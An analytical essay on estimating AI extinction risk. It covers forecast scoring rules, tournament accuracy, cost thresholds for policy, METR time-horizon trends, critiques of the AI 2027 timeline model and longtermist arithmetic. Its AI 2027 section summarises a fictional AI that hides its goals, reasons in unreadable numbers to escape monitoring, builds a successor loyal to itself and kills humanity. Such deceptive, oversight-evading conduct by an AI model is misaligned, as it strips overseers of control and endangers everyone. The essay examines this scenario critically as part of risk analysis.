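The two most common ways of scoring a forecast are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) defines the Brier score as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is negative, so dropping the minus sign gives a penalty that can be compared with the Brier score.

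| Penalty | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, event doesn't happen | 0.0001 | Almost 0 |
| Brier, event happens | 0.9801 | 0.999998 |
| Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 4.6 | 13.8 |

Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million. The event almost certainly won't happen, and the Brier penalty for exaggerating the risk ten-thousandfold will be only 0.0001. Ordinary differences in skill affect scores hundreds of times more. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* gives scores of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. Someone who greatly exaggerates remote dangers could therefore still have the better overall record by being slightly better at predicting elections.

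Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the exact probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the perfect forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better score.

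A footnote shows how these figures are derived. The forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, which make up 1 percent of the total. On those events, the perfect forecaster's average lead is about 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.01² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the lead shrinks to about 0.01² and 0.01³. Each forecaster's scores also vary by luck, with a variance that the footnote puts at about 0.1. Averaging over N forecasts reduces the effect of luck to about √(0.1/N), which has to be much smaller than the lead to tell the forecasters apart. N therefore has to be around 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and 1/0.01⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

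These numbers are so large because they assume that the two people forecast different sets of events. Most of the luck then comes from one of them happening to get an easier set. If they answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do, their scores are identical on 99 percent of them and the luck on those questions cancels out. A rough calculation, which is not in the essay, gives a much smaller number of forecasts for this case. For the logarithmic score, the perfect forecaster's average lead and the variance of the difference between the two scores are both about 0.000025, so a 95 percent chance of seeing the lead takes about 2.7/0.000025 forecasts, or 110,000. The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier score.

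Only about 1,100 of those 110,000 questions would concern events with a probability below 1 percent, so a tournament limited to such events could use a hundredth as many questions. Detecting gross exaggeration would take even fewer. Suppose someone gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if the 1 percent forecasts were accurate, the chance of that would be only about 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the difficulty when they call the overestimation of such risks "simply empirically undetectable".

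Nobody has tested forecasters in this way on anything like AI extinction. The tournament's 172 questions covered many subjects, and most were about more likely events. Even if a forecaster did well on 300 questions about dam failures and volcanic eruptions, that would be weak evidence of skill at judging AI, because those questions draw on different knowledge. The main obstacle is the lack of similar cases, which better scoring can't fix.

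Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. They infer that a person who is unsure should report the higher end of their range, although another of their footnotes says, more accurately, that the best answer is the mean. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100, the mean is about one in 300, far above the middle value of one in 10,000. Reporting the mean isn't really a bias if the government plans to calculate expected value, which requires the mean.

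### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about events in the next few years, so that its organizers could check whether the more accurate forecasters had different views about extinction. By September 2025 the answers to 38 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The questions covered scores on three AI benchmarks and the date when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent probability to what happened, and experts had given 24.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent.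 Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than they would have by simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. These assumptions had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly.

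The correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither people who worry about extinction nor people who don't can claim that better forecasters agree with them. Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, but that doesn't show they underestimated its danger. The danger depends only partly on progress on tests, and people who expected rapid progress could also have expected good safeguards.

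The results count against one claim by Narayanan and Kapoor, that anyone who does rely on these estimates should use the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts', because trained forecasters tend to outperform specialists. The superforecasters didn't outperform the experts on these questions, and they did worse on the ones about AI. But the lack of correlation supports the essay's larger point that we can't yet use a good short-run record to decide whose extinction estimate to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly found, in a separate survey, that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

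The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, though it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the published account of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, also makes a cautious case for combining forecasts. It concedes that AI researchers have no known talent for forecasting, but points out that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works when people's errors go in different directions. If most forecasters share a bias, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they do about AI risk, the average will have it too.

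More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. Later tournaments may be less informative about extinction because the medians are now public. Participants rewarded for predicting other people's answers could start from those medians, and estimates would then move closer together without new evidence.

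### What unreliable estimates leave open

A government that ignores these probabilities still has to decide what to do. If it declines to spend $1 billion on reducing the risk, it is acting as though the risk is too low, or the spending too ineffective, to be worth the money. Its decision therefore usually implies only that the odds are below some level.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving such a level. They report that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They comment that this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept for that label, which would put a techno-optimist's p(doom) at around 0.015 percent. They tell the story to show how loosely officials interpret such numbers. It does, but it also shows how hard it is to discuss a risk without some magnitude in mind.

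A reader commenting under the essay raised a more serious difficulty by asking how, if nobody can estimate the risk, the authors can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. They promised to argue for this in a later essay. They also describe several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as worried people being more likely to enter the field, but treat possible reasons for underestimating it as outside their scope. They justify this by saying that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a defensible rule about who has to justify a law, but it can't show that the risk is low. Biases could also lead forecasters to underestimate the risk, and titotal mentions the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the present and the wish to avoid frightening information.

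Ignorance doesn't justify a high estimate either. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked how likely the one at Yellowstone is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to say he is 99 percent sure that it won't, so he says 5 percent, about 700 times the scientific estimate of one in 14,000. People who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5 or 10 percent because they can't rule it out may be making the same mistake.

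Another commenter on the essay points out that policymakers need to estimate how much a proposed measure would change the risk. For asteroids, they can start from the chance of an impact if people do nothing. But if people do nothing about AI, there is no AI and so no risk. Forecasters might try to imagine that AI becomes more capable while nobody works on safety, but companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless for AI. That seems too strong, since a forecaster can compare two specific policies without defining a world that has neither. However, very few published estimates do this.

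### Choosing policies without agreeing on the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are beneficial even if the risk is negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence replied that policies should also be beneficial if the risk is high, which is a harder test to meet. A rule that companies must report serious accidents might be worth having whatever the risk, but it would be far from enough if the chance of catastrophe were 20 percent.

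A commenter under a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost, and then asking whether the plausible estimates are above or below that threshold. Suppose a measure would reduce the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of its current value, and the government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile as long as the risk is above about one in 80,000. The median estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts in the tournament are both above that, so the government doesn't need to know which group is right. If the measure costs $10 trillion, the threshold rises to 1.25 percent, which is above the superforecasters' median and below the experts'. The decision then depends on which group is right, and nobody has a reliable way to settle that.

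So cheap measures can be justified without a precise p(doom), while justifying the most expensive ones takes more precision than anyone can offer. The example also shows that the size of the reduction matters as much as the risk itself. A commenter under *Probabilities prioritization and Bayesian mindset* imagines an official who is told that a bill would halve the risk and doesn't need a debate about whether the risk was 27 percent to begin with. This is fair if the official has already decided to act and is choosing between measures of similar cost. The same commenter recommends robust decision making, a method that looks for plans that perform acceptably in many possible futures instead of the best plan for the most likely one.

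Eliezer Yudkowsky also dislikes p(doom), though he is far more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor. In the exchange recorded in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he argues that people should discuss the underlying factual questions and combine their answers into an overall guess only at the very end. He would rather ask people which policy they think would be enough to prevent disaster. Their answers could show that two people who both put the probability of disaster at 20 percent want very different laws.

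Cosmos Institute points out that governments fund preparations for pandemics without a headline probability of the next one. They can pay for several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and decide in advance what observed harm would lead them to do more. For AI, this approach depends on harm becoming visible while there is still time to respond, and people who fear a sudden loss of control doubt that it will.

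### Numerical safety limits

Some industries have to meet a numerical limit on risk. US guidance for large airliners says that any failure that would cause a catastrophic accident should have a probability of no more than around one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage. To check a new design without waiting for a billion hours of flying, engineers measure how often individual parts fail, work out which combinations of failures would be disastrous, and calculate how likely those combinations are.

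In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before building one. They named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project who considered the chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

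The atmosphere calculation used known physics, and airliner risk calculations use measured failure rates. An AI developer has neither for loss of control, so its estimate would have most of the weaknesses of any other p(doom), and the developer would have a financial interest in a low figure. If it published its reasoning, outsiders could still criticize and test specific assumptions, such as that a monitoring system will catch 99 percent of attempts to evade control.

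A limit like aviation's would also shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show that the risk is low enough. Unreliable estimates would then count against building the system, whereas they count against regulation under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, which requires the state to justify its estimate before it restricts anyone. No company could now show that it met a limit of one in a million, so that limit would in practice ban superintelligence until the science improved.

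## How forecasts of AI progress set a deadline

The time people have to make superintelligence safe depends on how soon someone can build it. Forecasts of AI progress supply this deadline, and many recent ones start from a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

### Extending METR's trend

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) timed experts on a range of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. That length was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The model itself may take much less than 50 minutes to finish such a task.

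The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added more long tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

These two doubling times lead to very different dates. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January 2026 figures. Five doublings would raise this to about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. That would take 35 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and less than 15 months if it doubles every 89 days.

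| Horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 5 | October 2028 | February 2027 |
| One working month, 80% success | 7.3 | March 2030 | September 2027 |
| One working year, 50% success | 8.6 | November 2030 | December 2027 |

Each further doubling of the time horizon widens the gap between the trends by about four months, so their dates differ by 20 months for month-long tasks and by almost three years for year-long ones. The dates for 80 percent success are later because horizons at that success rate are about five times shorter, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports. The starting point is also uncertain. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times its central estimate, a difference of more than one doubling.

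The faster trend has been more accurate so far. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks new results, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The seven-month trend wouldn't have reached 16 hours until about October. But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of those tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. So METR can't yet say whether AI is on course to complete month-long tasks in 2027 or 2028.

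The trend may also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that this will happen in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, and they can't keep increasing it at the same rate once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

Even a precise horizon would describe only the tasks METR chose. Models do much worse on "messier" tasks with less structure, and may do much better on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on such software tasks, but a 90 percent horizon of only hours or days. People could therefore correctly describe the same system as having a horizon of ten years or of one day, depending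 on which success rate they use.

The ability to do a month of coding doesn't make a program dangerous by itself. The trend sets a deadline for humanity only if AI that codes well also speeds up AI research, faster research soon produces superintelligence, and people then lose control of it.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known attempt to connect these steps is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a long-running forecasting leaderboard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their draft to make it more engaging.

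*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival a few months behind. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and each model helps build the next. By September 2027 it has a model, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. OpenBrain's researchers find suggestive but inconclusive evidence of this, and in October a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

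The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people, and the US government deploys it throughout the military and the economy. Once there are enough robots that the AI no longer needs humans, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a model whose reasoning people can read, outside researchers help make it safe, and a small committee ends up controlling a superintelligence.

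Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible. They then wrote the other ending to show how people might stay in control. They don't recommend either ending as a plan.

The appendices contain a lot of quantitative work, but it covers only part of the story.

| Step | Date in the story | How the authors arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents start to speed up coding and research | 2025–2026 | Extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores |
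| AI can do the work of the best human coders, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | Simulations that use METR's trend and other estimates |
| AI has goals its makers didn't intend, and hides them | September 2027 | "Best-guess speculation", drawing on experiments with existing models |
| The committee votes to continue | October 2027 | Narrated, after about 25 role-playing exercises |
| AI is much better than the best humans at every mental task | December 2027 | Estimates of how long human researchers would need, shortened to allow for AI's help |
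| AI takes control and kills everyone | After 2027, race ending only | Narrated |

*AI 2027* therefore derives its date mostly from the modeled steps and only narrates the steps that lead to catastrophe. It acknowledges that everything after 2026 is much less certain than what comes before, and that there is no consensus about what goals advanced AI would have. But the narrated parts are as full of figures as the modeled ones, including exact vote counts and 300,000 copies of Agent-4, so a reader can easily conclude that someone has calculated the date of human extinction. Carlsmith's method would require odds for the steps between a deceptive AI and the death of everyone, and the story gives none.

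Some of those steps depend on technical guesses that may be wrong. Agent-4 can hide its plans partly because it no longer reasons in English and instead passes itself long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest, readable English, their makers will find it much easier to notice bad goals, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

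The AI Futures Project compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It defends trying anyway, saying it would have learned less from an abstract claim that the AI would find some way to win. The comparison supports part of the argument, because you can expect a grandmaster to beat you without knowing how. It therefore wouldn't matter much if the biological weapon were the wrong guess. But everyone knows a chess player is trying to win. Whether an AI would be trying to defeat people is one of the main things in dispute, and you can't infer it from the AI's skill.

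### The dispute over the timeline model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the appendix behind the March 2027 date, uses two methods. The simpler one extends METR's trend until AI becomes a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The second method estimates when AI will reach the top score on a set of AI research tasks, then adds the months needed for skills those tasks don't test, such as handling huge codebases or working from vague instructions.

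The most controversial assumption is about whether the doubling time will change. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before, and Jurkovic gave 40 percent. They argued that someone who can plan a one-month project already has most of the skills for a two-month project, and noted that the doubling time seemed to have shortened in 2024.

The assumption that each doubling is quicker than the last has a large effect on the forecast date. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, which is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months each, these take 73 months, or until April 2031. If each doubling is 10 percent quicker than the last, they take 37 months, or until April 2028. The date then hardly depends on the horizon required. A horizon of 1,200 years, the top of Lifland's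 range, would arrive only four months later, and the horizon becomes infinite 45 months from the start. The full simulation adjusts these dates for other factors, including AI's own contribution to research.

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) attacked this assumption and much else. titotal, a computational physicist, objected that the case for ever-quicker doublings was conceptually weak, that the curves fitted past data badly, and that the second method was more elaborate than the first but worse. A graph in the public version also did not show what the model predicted. titotal was most bothered that people were making "life decisions" based on "shoddy toy models".

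Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, conceding several mistakes and paying titotal a $500 bounty. He still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and the model was the "least bad" one available. The authors later replaced the faulty graph. Lifland had already revised the model in May after comments from another reader, mostly to allow for diminishing returns to research. The revision moved the median date from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. titotal thought most of the objections applied to the revised version too.

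Other readers disagreed about how good a model has to be before anyone should use it. *The practical value of flawed models* defends making decisions with imperfect models, though it accepts much of the critique, and its author had already set the chance of ever-quicker doublings to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. People do have to plan without a good model, but the least bad model can still be poor, and one whose answer moves by three years when a single guess changes can't justify much confidence in a particular year. It can support the weaker claim that 2027 was possible. Even FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the appendix, called 2027 "conceivable" in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, where it explained why its own median was more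 than eight years away.

### What the date in the title meant

The overall forecasts in the April 2025 appendix, which adjusted for what the models left out, all had medians later than 2027 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80 percent range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033.

AI 2027 has that year in its title because it was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. A forecast can have an early mode and a much later median if it has a long tail. For example, someone might give 2027 a 15 percent chance and every other year less, but still think the event will probably happen after 2030. The authors added a note explaining this in November 2025, seven months after publication, but a title is much easier to remember than a probability distribution.

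### Grading and revisions

Unlike most warnings, *AI 2027* made many predictions that people could check. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Progress was especially slow on the measure of how much AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated this speedup for early 2025 because METR had not yet published a study that found little or no benefit. The leading companies' revenue was ahead of what *AI 2027* predicted, according to a clarification of the grading on the blog Second Thoughts.

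In a later assessment, the AI Futures Project estimated that the actual pace was 70–90 percent of the predicted one. It conceded that China had apparently not nationalized AI research in mid-2026, which was one of the story's main political events. The story's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The story also has a single dominant American company, while the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026 and presents a new version with three.

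The forecasts have moved both later and earlier. The team now forecasts an "automated coder", a slightly easier milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in the second-quarter update the team moved its dates slightly earlier again. If events continue at 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the automated coder will arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60 percent.

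The team has also stopped relying mainly on time horizons. It now says nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, which concedes much of titotal's criticism. Its preferred method extrapolates the speedup AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder is equivalent to a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If programmers are now only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in a METR study, reaching a 20-fold speedup takes 33 months. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

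Kokotajlo is encouraged that this method, the time horizons and a third method based on company revenue give similar dates. The agreement is less impressive because many of the inputs are not measurements but guesses by the same few people, who admit they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views. Personal judgment also explains much of the disagreement within the team. One author traced part of the gap between his dates and Kokotajlo's to "a pure vibes-level difference", according to the AI Futures Project.

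### Slower forecasts

Most specialists expect AI to progress more slowly than the heads of AI companies do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of these leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In June 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast for when they will agree is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

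These dates are for a harder milestone than Kokotajlo's. The panel's AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated coder only has to replace programmers. This difference explains some of the 20-year gap. Most of the rest probably comes from disagreement about whether automating programming would lead to the automation of everything else within a few years, as *AI 2027* assumes.

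The panel's results have had problems too. For an earlier report, the institute asked panelists how the panel would judge future AI progress, then presented the answers as the panelists' own probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected this after criticism, including a detailed explanation of the error by titotal. Forecasts of slow progress can also be wrong, as the superforecasters' were about the mathematics Olympiad.

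In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a reason to expect slow change even if AI keeps getting more capable. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products widely, as the legal scholarship review site Jotwell explains. For example, a company may release a better language model this year, but a law firm still needs a legal research tool built on it, and then has to check the tool's work and retrain its staff. Measurements like METR's mostly track invention. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan stresses that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

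This is a strong argument against expecting the whole economy to change by 2028. It is weaker against the first half of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain uses its best models inside the company to do AI research and doesn't need anyone else to adopt them. Slow adoption matters again in the race ending, where the AI gains power because the government, the military and industry hand their work to it within months, and because people build robots at enormous speed. If institutions adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a superintelligence could exist in a data center well before it had the means to replace humanity. Someone who fears superintelligence could answer that it might speed up its own adoption, as the AI does in the story by persuading officials.

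*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal to their essay, suggests that people may like the idea mainly because they want it to be true, and says that the urgency of governing AI "cannot be overstated". If that were literally true, governing AI would be equally urgent whether the deadline was 2028 or 2050, and there would be no need to forecast the date.

### Missing a date and warning too late

In a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo correctly predicted some important developments, including sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. A scorecard with the same title, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one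 as clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade in importance.

If 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, many people will remember a failed prediction, even though the forecasters never called it certain. Those people may pay less attention to a later warning with better evidence. Some people will also have changed their careers or savings because of the date. Lawmakers who rush to meet a deadline may pass rules that don't fit the AI that eventually arrives.

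Warning too late could be worse, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose an international agreement to limit the largest training runs would take four years to negotiate and put into effect. A government deciding whether to start needs to know the chance that dangerous AI arrives within four years, which it can't work out from the median date alone. If the chance is 15 percent, starting now may be worthwhile even if the median is 2045. People who accept the panel's dates can therefore still support early preparation. A forecaster who wants to encourage it can publish the chance for each period without putting a year in the title.

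Governments could also write a rule that takes effect when tests show AI has a given ability, such as completing month-long research projects without help, so they wouldn't have to predict the date. This requires tests that still work at that level, which METR's currently don't, and access to models that companies haven't released. The AI Futures Project expects companies' internal models to pull further ahead of public ones as AI research speeds up, in which case a rule that relied on public models would take effect too late.

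### Whether predicting a race encourages one

One objection to *AI 2027* is that it could help bring about the race it describes. At every decision in the story, OpenBrain and the White House continue because China is close behind. The AI Futures Project also concludes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive military advantage. An official who believes this, and that the contest may be over in two years, has a reason to go faster.

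The authors say that the story is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and everybody dies in the ending in which OpenBrain races. They prefer the choice to slow down, and list an international deal as one way a race could end. The race was already under way when they wrote the story. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had predicted AGI within five years, and companies were spending heavily to get there first.

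Whether a reader concludes that countries should race or stop depends on which part of the argument they believe. The model of how quickly AI will improve is a reason to hurry for readers who expect to control the result. The reason to stop comes from the story of people losing control, which has less evidence behind it. A reader who trusts the numbers but dismisses the story as fiction could therefore easily favor racing. This is close to the position of Good, who wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early.

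Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Some officials have cited *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show what they would have done without it. China apparently hasn't nationalized its AI research, which is weak evidence against the strongest version of the objection. But companies and governments can race without nationalization.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If governments slowed AI development because of a forecast for 2028, the predicted event might not happen that year, and the forecast would look wrong. The AI Futures Project now says that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This is a sensible way to avoid counting a successful warning as a failed forecast. But it also lets the forecasters excuse a missed date after any slowdown, however small, unless they say beforehand how much delay a given pause should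 cause.

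## How moral stakes are combined with the odds

To decide what to do about AI, people need to consider how likely a disaster is and when it might happen, but also how much they care about what they could lose and what they would give up to make the loss less likely. Many writers multiply the size of the possible loss by its probability and compare the result with what people would have to give up to reduce the risk. Others hold that nobody may expose humanity to such a risk without permission, whatever the benefits, and a few consider disaster so certain that the exact odds make no difference. People who agree on the odds can therefore support opposite policies.

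### Multiplying lives by probabilities

About 8 billion people are alive, so a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths. In this example either everyone dies or nobody does, so exactly 800 million deaths is not a possible outcome, but the figure is useful for comparing actions. Cutting the risk from 10 to 9 percent saves 80 million lives in expectation, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

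The total becomes enormous if it includes people who haven't been born. Bostrom made the best-known calculation in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He supposed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (one part in 10⁸) then saves a hundred million expected lives. He considered this conservative because it leaves out space colonization and minds that run on computers.

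Calculations like this support longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily or decisively in present choices. The philosopher David Thorstad, a prominent critic of this view, quotes Bostrom's passage at the start of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts on how people have inflated the value of reducing such risks.

With a stake this large, the probability hardly matters. Even if a measure worked a thousand times less well than Bostrom supposed, it would still save 100,000 expected lives. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky devised and Bostrom later retold. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fantastic reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you give his promise, he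 can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a sufficiently huge prize to a certain good. Most people don't want to be fanatics, but Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose you can choose between saving a million lives for certain and a 99 percent chance of saving a billion. Most people would take the gamble. They would probably also accept another 1 percent cut in their chances for another thousandfold increase in the lives saved, and so on. After about 1,400 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Anyone who wants to stop somewhere has to explain why that trade is bad when the one before it was good.

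A simpler reply is that a 10 percent risk isn't tiny. This is a good answer for a government that could lower the risk by a whole percentage point, but a weaker one for a donor whose money might change the odds by one part in a billion. Still, a single vote in a national election has a similarly small chance of changing the result, and few people think voting is irrational for that reason.

### When a higher risk makes safety worth less

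Thorstad's other objection gets stronger as the risk rises. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that saving humanity this century is worth less if something else will probably destroy it in the next. Suppose that every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity survives this century's danger, the expected value of the future, including the century just saved, is *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20 percent per century, that equals the value of only five centuries.

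This greatly lowers Bostrom's estimate. His assumptions give a billion lives per century, so the future holds 5 billion expected lives instead of 10¹⁶, and the risk reduction he considers, one part in 10⁸, saves 50 lives instead of 100 million. If the risk were 0.2 percent per century, the same reduction would save 5,000. A person who thinks humanity is in grave and lasting danger should therefore value a small reduction in this century's risk less than an optimist does.

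*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a related point with an economic model. Economists discount future benefits partly because people may die before they can enjoy them, and the possibility of extinction is another reason to discount them. According to the paper's subtitle, acknowledging the risk of extinction therefore "reduces the incentive to prevent it".

These arguments assume that the risk lasts. Many longtermists, including Ord, expect it to fall to almost nothing if humanity gets through the next century or so, which would leave the distant future with most of its value. Thorstad doubts this because the risk would have to fall to a tiny fraction of its present level and stay there for a very long time.

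One popular explanation of how the danger could end is that superintelligence would end it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who speak about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that superintelligent AI would solve existential threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. This is also an argument for building it, so a longtermist who relies on it to defend the value of the distant future must want someone to build superintelligence eventually, and can object only to building it too early or too carelessly.

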